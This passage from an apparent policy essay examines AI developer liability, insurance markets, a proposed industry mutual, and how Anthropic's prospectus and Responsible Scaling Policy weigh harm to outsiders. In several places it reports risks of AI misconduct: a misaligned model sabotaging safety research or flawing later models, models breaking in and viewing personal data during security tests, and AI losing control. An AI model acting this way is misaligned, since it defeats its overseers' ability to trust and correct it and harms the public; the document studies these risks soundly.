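Evidence from other industries suggests that moderate liability can encourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate costs, firms with more liability did more research and introduced more products, perhaps because they were looking for safer designs. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. At very high costs, the effect was negative.

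Galasso and Luo found that liability can both encourage and discourage medical innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) reports that inventors patented fewer medical devices after US states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits are willing to pay for safer equipment. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines what happened after the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt and patients sued the large chemical company that had supplied one of the implant's materials. Suppliers became reluctant to sell essential materials to implant makers, and innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices.

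The same could happen with the startup that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model and cannot pay its victims. The victims would make their claims against the model's developer instead, which may earn very little from medicine and could ban medical uses. Trout's rule would make such bans more likely for the most dangerous applications, because the developer would be the only party anyone could sue. A ban might save lives if it kept AI from controlling a power grid, but it could lead to deaths if it blocked chatbots that help diagnose rare diseases. We can't tell from patent counts which kind of application was lost.

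None of these studies covers a race for a very large prize or punitive damages like Weil's, which in the example are 500 times the harm done. In an abstract model by Chen et al., making companies pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can benefit society even if it reduces research. But when research could specifically reduce the risk of an extreme disaster, no liability rule in the model produces the best outcome, and regulation can do better.

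### Harm across borders, and harm with no plaintiff

An outsider may live in a different country from the developer. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. A patient misinformed by the chatbot could probably sue the local company, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

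Even a patient who won might not get paid. Weil notes that a foreign judgment is hard to enforce when the developer has few assets in the victim's country, and that strict rules in one country might drive developers to another. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The EU's product directive solves part of the problem by making an importer or representative inside the EU liable too. But a poorer country with a small market has less power to insist on a local representative. Tran instead suggests shared compensation funds, like those for people injured by vaccines, but doubts that countries in an AI arms race would agree on one.

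Some harms have no obvious plaintiff in any country. If AI-generated lies change the result of an election, every voter is affected, but nobody has an individual injury to take to court. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with such cases, though he doubts that these particular harms are large. State attorneys general can sometimes sue on behalf of the public, as they are doing over ChatGPT, but only if the company has broken some existing law. Haykel discusses a different remedy, a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. It could help people whose harm nobody can trace to a particular system, but it would give developers a reason to be more careful only if each developer's contribution depended on its own risk.

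Liability also misses developers who make other people's systems more dangerous. Weil gives the example of Meta, which released its Llama 3.1 model for anyone to download in 2024. He thinks this plausibly helped other companies catch up with the leading labs, which may then have felt pressure to rush out new products. If one of those products injured someone, the victim could sue the lab that made it, but Meta would owe nothing for adding to that pressure.

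## Can insurers price AI risk and make developers safer?

A liable developer may gamble that it will never have to pay, or that it will go bankrupt before paying in full. Compulsory insurance would make it pay in advance, whether or not anything goes wrong. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, an insurer that covers the full amount must charge at least $200 million a year to break even. The developer pays less if it can show the insurer that it has reduced the danger.

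The insurance market does little today to price AI risk or make developers safer. American insurers are asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and the new AI policies are small.

### How a premium could change a developer's choice

In the testing example, a developer with $5 billion skips its safety tests because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the law requires it to insure against the full $20 billion harm. An insurer that can check for testing would charge at least $1.4 billion for an untested model, which has a 7 percent chance of causing the harm, and at least $400 million for a tested one, which has a 2 percent chance. Skipping the tests would add $1 billion to the premium and earn the developer only $400 million, so it would test. It might then decide not to release the model, because a tested model earns only $300 million before the premium,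 which is less than the premium itself.

The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because three-quarters of the premium would cover losses that its victims now bear. A requirement to insure can be very effective if other businesses enforce it. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, so when the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's oil exports plummeted. Gregory Allen describes this case in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

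Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it follows a safety standard, or refuse to pay if it broke the policy's terms. Some also fund research. For example, insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study fires caused by electrical equipment (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026), and American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles. An insurer may value safety more than its customers do, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner may ignore that benefit, but an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood saves money on those houses too.

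### How insurance can make a developer careless

Moral hazard is the loss of caution when somebody else will pay for an accident. If the insurer cannot tell whether a developer has tested its model, it has to charge the same premium either way. The insured developer then saves $400 million by skipping the tests, and the insurer bears the extra risk. Without insurance, a strictly liable developer with $20 billion of its own would have tested, so in this case insurance increases the danger.

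Insurers usually remedy this by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Here the developer would have to pay the first $8 billion of any claim, because testing is worthwhile to it only if it stands to lose at least that much. A developer with $5 billion cannot pay that, so only inspection would work.

Insurance also changes little where the developer isn't liable, because a liability policy pays only what the company legally owes. If courts would not hold OpenAI liable for a scam that someone ran with its model, its insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. If outsiders in the testing example could prove only a quarter of their losses, the extra premium for an untested model would fall from $1 billion to $250 million, and the developer would skip the tests again.

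An insurer can also save money by making its client harder to sue. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He favours clear, strict liability partly because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvring, such as hiding evidence of negligence.

### When thousands of losses arrive together

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time. An insurer with 1,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI error, would expect to pay $100 million a year. If the errors were independent, claims would exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the businesses used the same model and it failed for all of them at once, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average would still be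 $100 million a year, but the insurer would need about 50 times as much money available to pay claims.

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one provider's failure could realistically cause losses for many insured businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurers normally pass some of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but a reinsurer faces the same problem if one event hits all of its clients.

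Even a single developer's risk is hard to price. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so claims from two years ago involve much weaker systems. Losses also vary enormously. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about C$812, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a deepfake of its executives. Insurers may not have access to the most dangerous models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

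Trout and colleagues suggest testing each AI system and using the results in place of missing claims data. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would give regulators several estimates to compare, though all of them could be wrong.

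An insurer that underestimated the danger would set too small a surcharge for an untested model, and the developer would pay it and skip the tests. Competition could make this more likely, because the insurer that most underestimates the danger can offer the lowest price.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Many businesses have liability policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Their report came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC therefore gains if businesses decide that their ordinary policies are not enough.

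Insurers have started to remove the silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. Its exclusion of generative AI from general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, CSIS reports, and most of the filings use the office's three templates. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to the news site The Information. In July, Verisk confirmed it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

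These figures count requests and approvals, not the policies that now contain an exclusion. AIG, for example, asked for the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Each state regulator sees only the filings in its own state, and Allen writes that nobody has put together a national picture.

Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It could then refuse to defend a customer because the victim's lawyer had mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

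When a deployer's policy has such an exclusion, the insurer pays nothing, and the developer's standard terms limit the deployer's compensation to about a year's fees. The deployer has to pay an injured outsider from its own money, and the outsider bears any loss the deployer cannot cover.

Allen reproduces a table from the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, showing whether eight kinds of business policy cover 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 are limited and 13 are available. This count overstates the gap, because a risk covered by one policy still counts as excluded under the other seven. If exactly one policy covered each risk, the table would still show 98 exclusions. However, the available combinations include general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage. Injured outsiders are especially likely to need that cover, and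 the new templates could remove it.

Silent cover may also prove worthless. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Similar disputes could follow a break-in by an AI agent. A cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent's actions.

A few insurers now sell policies that mention AI explicitly. CSIS describes these:

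| Insurer | What its AI policy covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that misses an agreed target for accuracy or errors |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, up to $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents certified against AIUC's own standard and tested every quarter, up to $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large businesses over their use of generative AI |
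| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

AXA XL's policy doesn't cover companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Munich Re's mostly covers customer loss, since it pays when the system performs badly, whether or not anyone outside the business is hurt. AIUC's largest policy would cover 0.25 percent of the $20 billion harm in the testing example.

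Developers have some insurance, but far too little for a disaster. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may lack capacity. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that a company funds to cover itself. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, it adds no outside money for victims and no independent inspector.

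### Allen's four measures

Allen thinks that businesses will avoid AI if they cannot insure it. In September 2026 he proposed four measures to bring insurers back:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and the law would require them to report severe ones.
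- State and federal officials would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for disasters too large for private insurers. The government would pay only after the responsible company and the rest of the industry had paid their shares.
- Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers would not have to rely on what their customers told them.

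The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since some existing policies already pay AI claims and a specialised market is likely to develop. Allen replies that better data and verification would help that market develop faster, and that a government backstop would cost nothing if nobody needed it. But a backstop can do harm before anyone uses it, if developers take more risks because they expect the government to pay.

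Allen treats slower adoption as the main harm from the exclusions, but outsiders may benefit when a business gives up a use of AI that is not worth its risk. The exclusions are a poor way to prevent such uses, however, because they deter companies with assets to lose, while a start-up with almost nothing may carry on uninsured and leave its victims uncompensated.

The plan for independent verifiers could also shift losses onto outsiders. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored Allen's research. A bill in Ohio would presume that a verified company is not liable for harms in the category the verifier checked. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or hid serious risks it found later. If the verifier simply missed a danger, the victim would probably bear the loss.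 Connecticut has passed a milder law, under which verification counts as evidence in court. Its pilot starts in July 2027.

Weil objects that developers would pick the most lenient verifiers, as banks once shopped around for favourable credit ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers and police their independence, and that an insurer relying on them would still risk its own money. But under a law like Ohio's, the insurer would risk much less, because its verified customers would rarely be liable.

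### Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

Insurers are treating AI much as they once treated hacking. They began selling narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s and then excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies. A large specialised market developed over about 20 years.

In 2025, law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff studied that history for lessons about AI and concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed as regulators. According to CSIS's account of their study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Trout cites their finding that insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about breaches. This reduced what companies owed but made it harder for anyone to learn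 from the breaches.

Allen gives insurers more credit in one part of his paper, writing that their requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. Both accounts could be true, since a questionnaire can become the standard checklist without making the companies that fill it in much safer. Allen accepts the criticism. Because cyber insurers never pooled incident data systematically or gained a reliable view of their customers' security, he wants both in place for AI from the start. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents.

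Another reply is that cyber insurance is an unusually hard case. Criminals can respond to insurance by demanding larger ransoms, and both their methods and the technology change quickly. Trout finds better results for some other kinds of insurance. Insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm, although insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to do little good and sometimes makes companies less careful. In an American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

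Ordinary insurance for businesses that use AI resembles cyber insurance. Both have many customers, policies that are mostly too small to justify a thorough inspection, and technology that changes constantly. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that such policies will regulate AI by themselves. It is weaker for the few developers facing enormous claims, although some of the worst cases, such as a terrorist using AI to make a weapon, would again involve a criminal whom no insurer can inspect.

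### When Trout expects insurance to work

Trout, who works for AIUC but did this research without its funding, argues that insurance reduces harm only under two conditions. Companies must have had too little reason to be careful before they were insured, and insurers must do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

He argues that insurers have more to add when a rare disaster would hurt outsiders than when the victims are customers, because a company that harms its customers may lose business anyway. He says insurers also work harder for a few large customers than for thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get much more attention. An insurer can't rely on past claims to work out the right price for covering a possible disaster, since the first claim might ruin it.

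Trout sees considerable potential in insuring developers of the most advanced AI against catastrophes that hurt outsiders. These developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Each has too little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals could copy, and an accident at one could damage the reputation of all. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Insurers are used to thinking about rare disasters, and a shared insurer could fund the research that no single developer wants to pay for.

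He does not expect this to happen without legislation. He recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, encourages developers to form a specialised insurer, and forbids them to rely on their own captive insurers.

He does not think the main problem is that developers have too little money to pay damages. Commercial insurance can cover a company for at most about $20 billion, and the largest technology companies could pay that themselves. In 2025 he was unsure whether Anthropic could, but it could now. He also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

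A premium of $200 million a year may also have little effect on a developer that expects to gain hundreds of billions. If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, insurers would have more influence through inspections and the power to refuse cover. The insurer would then be acting as a licensing authority, and the public would have to trust its judgement.

Insurance of $20 billion would also do little for the victims of the largest disasters. If Anthropic caused $1 trillion of harm, the insurance would raise the share the company could pay from 13 to 15 percent. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of only about $1.1 trillion, which they also need for fires, storms and car crashes.

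### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover reactors at a price that electricity companies could pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and the scheme now works in layers:

1. The operator of a plant buys about $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers. The pool sends engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums to what they find.
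2. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country pays a share of the excess. The two layers together come to roughly $16 billion.
3. Above that amount, the operators owe nothing. The Act says that Congress will take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but it sets no money aside.

If an accident caused $100 billion in damage, the industry would pay about $16 billion. Taxpayers would cover the remaining $84 billion if Congress approved the money; otherwise, the victims would bear the loss. The federal support that CSIS describes behind the two private layers therefore depends partly on future legislation.

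The second layer gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. Reddy writes that this helped bring about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. But Congress added the second layer in 1975, and Trout notes that operators set up no effective body of their own until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which suggests that the fear of having to pay was not enough. This is a reason for caution about the proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs, which would make AI companies liable for one another's unpaid damages in the hope that they would monitor each other and perhaps insure each other too.

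Copying the scheme for AI would be difficult. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single local event. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and insurers might argue for years about whether these counted as one disaster. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over a $1.4 billion claim until January 2024 because the policies excluded acts of war. Allen therefore wants the law to define an AI catastrophe in advance and to name the official who declares one.

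The AIUC report sketches a version with about $500 million of private cover, an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and the government covering losses above both. The report criticises the US terrorism insurance programme as a subsidy that encourages carelessness. Investors could carry part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends. Bondholders would earn interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified disaster happened.

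None of these layers would cover the wider economic damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped investing. Workers who lost their jobs in the slump would have no claim against the developer, so liability insurers would not have included those losses in their premiums.

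### An insurer owned by the AI companies

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers, who elect its board, share its losses and benefit if claims fall. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and how it encouraged people to build in brick. Shipowners have covered one another's liabilities in a similar way for about 170 years.

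*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposes a mutual for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their spending on safety research. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC with a third partner, according to Fortune (2025), and Trout works there too. The company could gain a great deal of business if governments came to rely on insurance to regulate AI.

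In the testing example, a mutual could help by making testing a condition of membership. If the three developers are liable for any harm they cause and share all claims equally, each is again tempted to skip its tests, because its rivals would pay two-thirds of the added claims. But all three would vote to require testing, because each is better off if everyone tests than if nobody does.

For this to work, members have to let rivals or the mutual's staff inspect their unreleased models. A developer that disliked the rules could leave unless the law required membership, so Trout wants a mandate. He says it could also protect members from competition law when they agree on safety practices.

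The members would still have too little reason to prevent harm that neither they nor the mutual could pay for. Suppose one member has $131 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the mutual covers $20 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce expected losses to outsiders and the companies by $5 billion. But it would save the member only about $655 million and the mutual $100 million. Their combined savings of $755 million are less than the precaution's cost, so a mutual that considered only its members' money would vote against it.

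## Whose losses do the AI companies' own risk documents count?

A company's managers can choose to prevent harm that neither they nor their insurer would pay for. Their published risk documents are some evidence of whether they do. In its share prospectus, Anthropic treats harm to outsiders mainly as a financial risk to its investors. Its safety policy deals directly with harm to the world, but Anthropic decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and some of its commitments apply only if its rivals are equally careful.

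### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares on an American stock exchange, a company must publish a prospectus that lists what could go wrong for buyers. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

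Anthropic wrote cautiously about extinction in its SEC filing, saying that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and outside it, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage at length). Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it is downplaying the danger. Anthropic was blunter elsewhere, telling investors that its best models have shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that people have already got around some of its safeguards.

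Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also described a danger from its own use of Claude. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models.

A severe incident could hurt customers and the public, and leave Anthropic facing liability, regulatory costs and a loss of trust (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). Anthropic warned that the harm might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Victims would bear any losses that remained after the insurance and the company's own money ran out, though Anthropic did not say so.

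Sellers reports that Anthropic has also promised some uncapped indemnities. Investors need to know about these because they shift customers' losses, such as the cost of a copyright suit, to shareholders. Outsiders have no contract with Anthropic, so investors bear their losses only if a court or regulator makes the company pay.

Anthropic also listed caution as a risk. It may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show a need for more work, and it warned that this could hurt its competitive position and relationships with customers. In the testing example, an honest prospectus would include both the $400 million the developer gives up by waiting and the part of the $20 billion harm the developer would have to pay for. The developer would have no particular reason to mention the rest of the harm.

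### Chakravorti's public risk statement

Chakravorti objects to that omission. He writes that catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents all appear in the prospectus "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". The company's frankness about AI risk also appears as a potential cost, since the company warned that its public statements on the subject "may be used against us in litigation".

The filing does mention harm to outsiders. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during its security tests, including one in which a model looked at an individual's personal information, but described them as possible causes of lawsuits and lost business.

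Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement", in addition to its prospectus, about how its products could harm the public. He compared the prospectus with his register of AI harms and found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention the loss of human skills. The statement would have to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

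He bases the demand partly on Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation. That status requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law also requires the company to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

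The duty to balance these interests is weaker than it sounds, because the people a company harms can't sue to enforce it unless they are also shareholders. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least $2 million of stock.

A prospectus exists to inform investors, which is the obvious objection to Chakravorti. Mills points out that every company going public has to list its risks for them. Chakravorti doesn't really dispute this, so he asks for a second document instead of a longer prospectus. But he also argues that harm to the public may eventually cost shareholders money. If he is right, a good prospectus should already cover that harm. His proposal is most useful for harms that will never cost shareholders money, such as a wrong decision about somebody who never finds out that an AI system made it.

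Shareholders' losses can still be large enough to justify expensive precautions. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic went public on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raising more than $81 billion. The earlier example of a mutual insurer included only the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand. If a disaster would also make the shares worthless, a 1 percent chance of it costs shareholders $15 billion on average. A precaution that halves the risk is then worth $7.5 billion to them, so they should be willing to spend $1 billion on it.

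Spending $20 billion on the precaution would not be worthwhile for shareholders. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage to outsiders, the same precaution would save outsiders $50 billion on average, so society would gain well over the $20 billion spent. Raising the damage to $100 trillion would make no difference to shareholders, who can't lose more than their shares. The shares become worthless only if the disaster ruins the company. If nobody could prove which company's model was responsible, the shares might fall very little.

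### Which harms trigger safeguards?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its stated aim is for the benefits of Anthropic's models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". It sets four thresholds, and for each one Anthropic lists what it plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

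| What AI becomes able to do | Harm in question | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Catastrophic damage | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security at least as strong | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
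| Stand in for the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | An event at least as bad as COVID-19 | Extend the existing protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work that people have entrusted to it | Irreversibly higher odds of a global catastrophe | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong case that the AI won't do this |
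| Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | All of the above, arriving very quickly | Log and analyse all critical development work, research better security, test alignment, and get an outside review | Make a strong case that neither state-backed users nor the company's own insiders could use the AI to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such forecast for new weapons.

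None of these thresholds is a number of deaths or dollars. The closest is a reference to COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and uses separate documents to address laws that set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

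The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A $20 billion loss of property would count as catastrophic under California's definition but be far below OpenAI's threshold. Google DeepMind's framework, at least in its 2025 versions, relied instead, like Anthropic's, on what a model could do, such as whether it could give serious help to somebody making a weapon.

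Putting a number on harm makes it easier to argue afterwards about whether a company missed its own standard. The number is less useful for choosing safeguards, because the company has to do that before anybody knows how many people a model might hurt. At that stage, it can test what the model is able to do.

Every failure described so far would fall below these thresholds. A deleted database, a fake nude image or a break-in during a test is not a catastrophe by Anthropic's definition. The company covers other harms in its usage policy and studies some of them separately. But its policy on catastrophes does not report how much ordinary damage its models do to outsiders.

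Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to explain whether a model does the world enough good to justify the danger of building and releasing it. Profit as such doesn't count as a benefit to the world, so officially Anthropic isn't weighing its own gain against outsiders' losses, and the test is much broader than any shareholder would apply.

But the people who gain from a model may not be the people it harms. Suppose a model brings its users $50 billion of benefit and has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the release passes a comparison of total costs and benefits, whether or not anybody would compensate the strangers. Liability would make the developer pay them, at least up to the limit of its assets, while the comparison only requires that the winners could have paid them.

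### When a rival is less careful

The separation between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations is fairly new. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would be adding only a little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

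In February 2026, version 3.0 moved this concern from a footnote to the centre of the policy. Anthropic now writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the world might become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic instead commits to staying in line with the recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

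*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic describes many of its detailed safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Missing one would "reflect poorly" on the company.

Other developers' documents contain similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI could do so only if the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, it announced the change, and its safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

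Clauses like these assume an external loss that any developer could set off. Suppose the chance that somebody uses AI for an attack that does $1 trillion of damage is 0.1 percent a year while two developers both guard their models. If one drops its safeguards, attackers turn to its model and the chance rises to 2 percent. If the other then does the same, the chance rises only to 2.1 percent, since most attackers already have what they need. The first developer to drop its safeguards adds $19 billion a year to the expected harm, and the second adds $1 billion.

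The second developer's safeguards do now achieve much less, but that doesn't justify dropping them. If dropping them earned the developer $400 million, outsiders would lose more than twice that amount, even though total risk would rise by only a twentieth. OpenAI's condition about not "meaningfully" adding to the risk could permit or forbid this, depending on whether one compares the extra $1 billion of expected harm with the $20 billion already expected or with the developer's $400 million gain.

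The argument is much weaker for other losses. A developer cannot use a rival's carelessness as an excuse when the damage falls on its own training run or customers, because those losses depend on its own model. The argument is also weak for an AI that does harm on its own initiative. If each careless developer has an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as the first.

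Anthropic's separate argument, that it should avoid falling behind the leading AI developers, is harder to assess. A careful company's safety research may well protect people from other companies' models as well as its own. But the argument treats the company's commercial success as a benefit to the world, and a company that reasons this way could justify nearly any release that keeps it competitive. An outsider would want to know how much the safety research achieves and whether other developers use it.

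Some of the recommendations would also be worth following if no other company did. One is that companies should prevent insiders, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules for using the most powerful models. Whether Anthropic can restrict its own chief executive depends little on what its rivals do. Such controls would slow the company's work somewhat, which may be why they are hard to promise.

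### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic makes the initial decision about whose losses count in its own risk documents. It also writes the thresholds, and it changed two of the four, on AI research and new weapons, between its previous risk report and its August *Risk Report* (2026).

The threshold for AI research shows how much room for judgement this leaves. Anthropic counts it as met if AI could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If AI systems would ordinarily improve ninefold in a year, measured by the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms, they would have to improve about 81-fold in that year. It is enough for Anthropic to expect this, even if it has not happened yet.

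METR, which also investigated the break-ins, reviewed the August report's discussion of this risk with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the review. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it described every one that mattered to its conclusions.

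Anthropic also told investors about the same threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that on November 2 the company added to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On November 9, it published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these conclusions can both be true, because the safety report's is about a single model and the prospectus's is about where the research is going.

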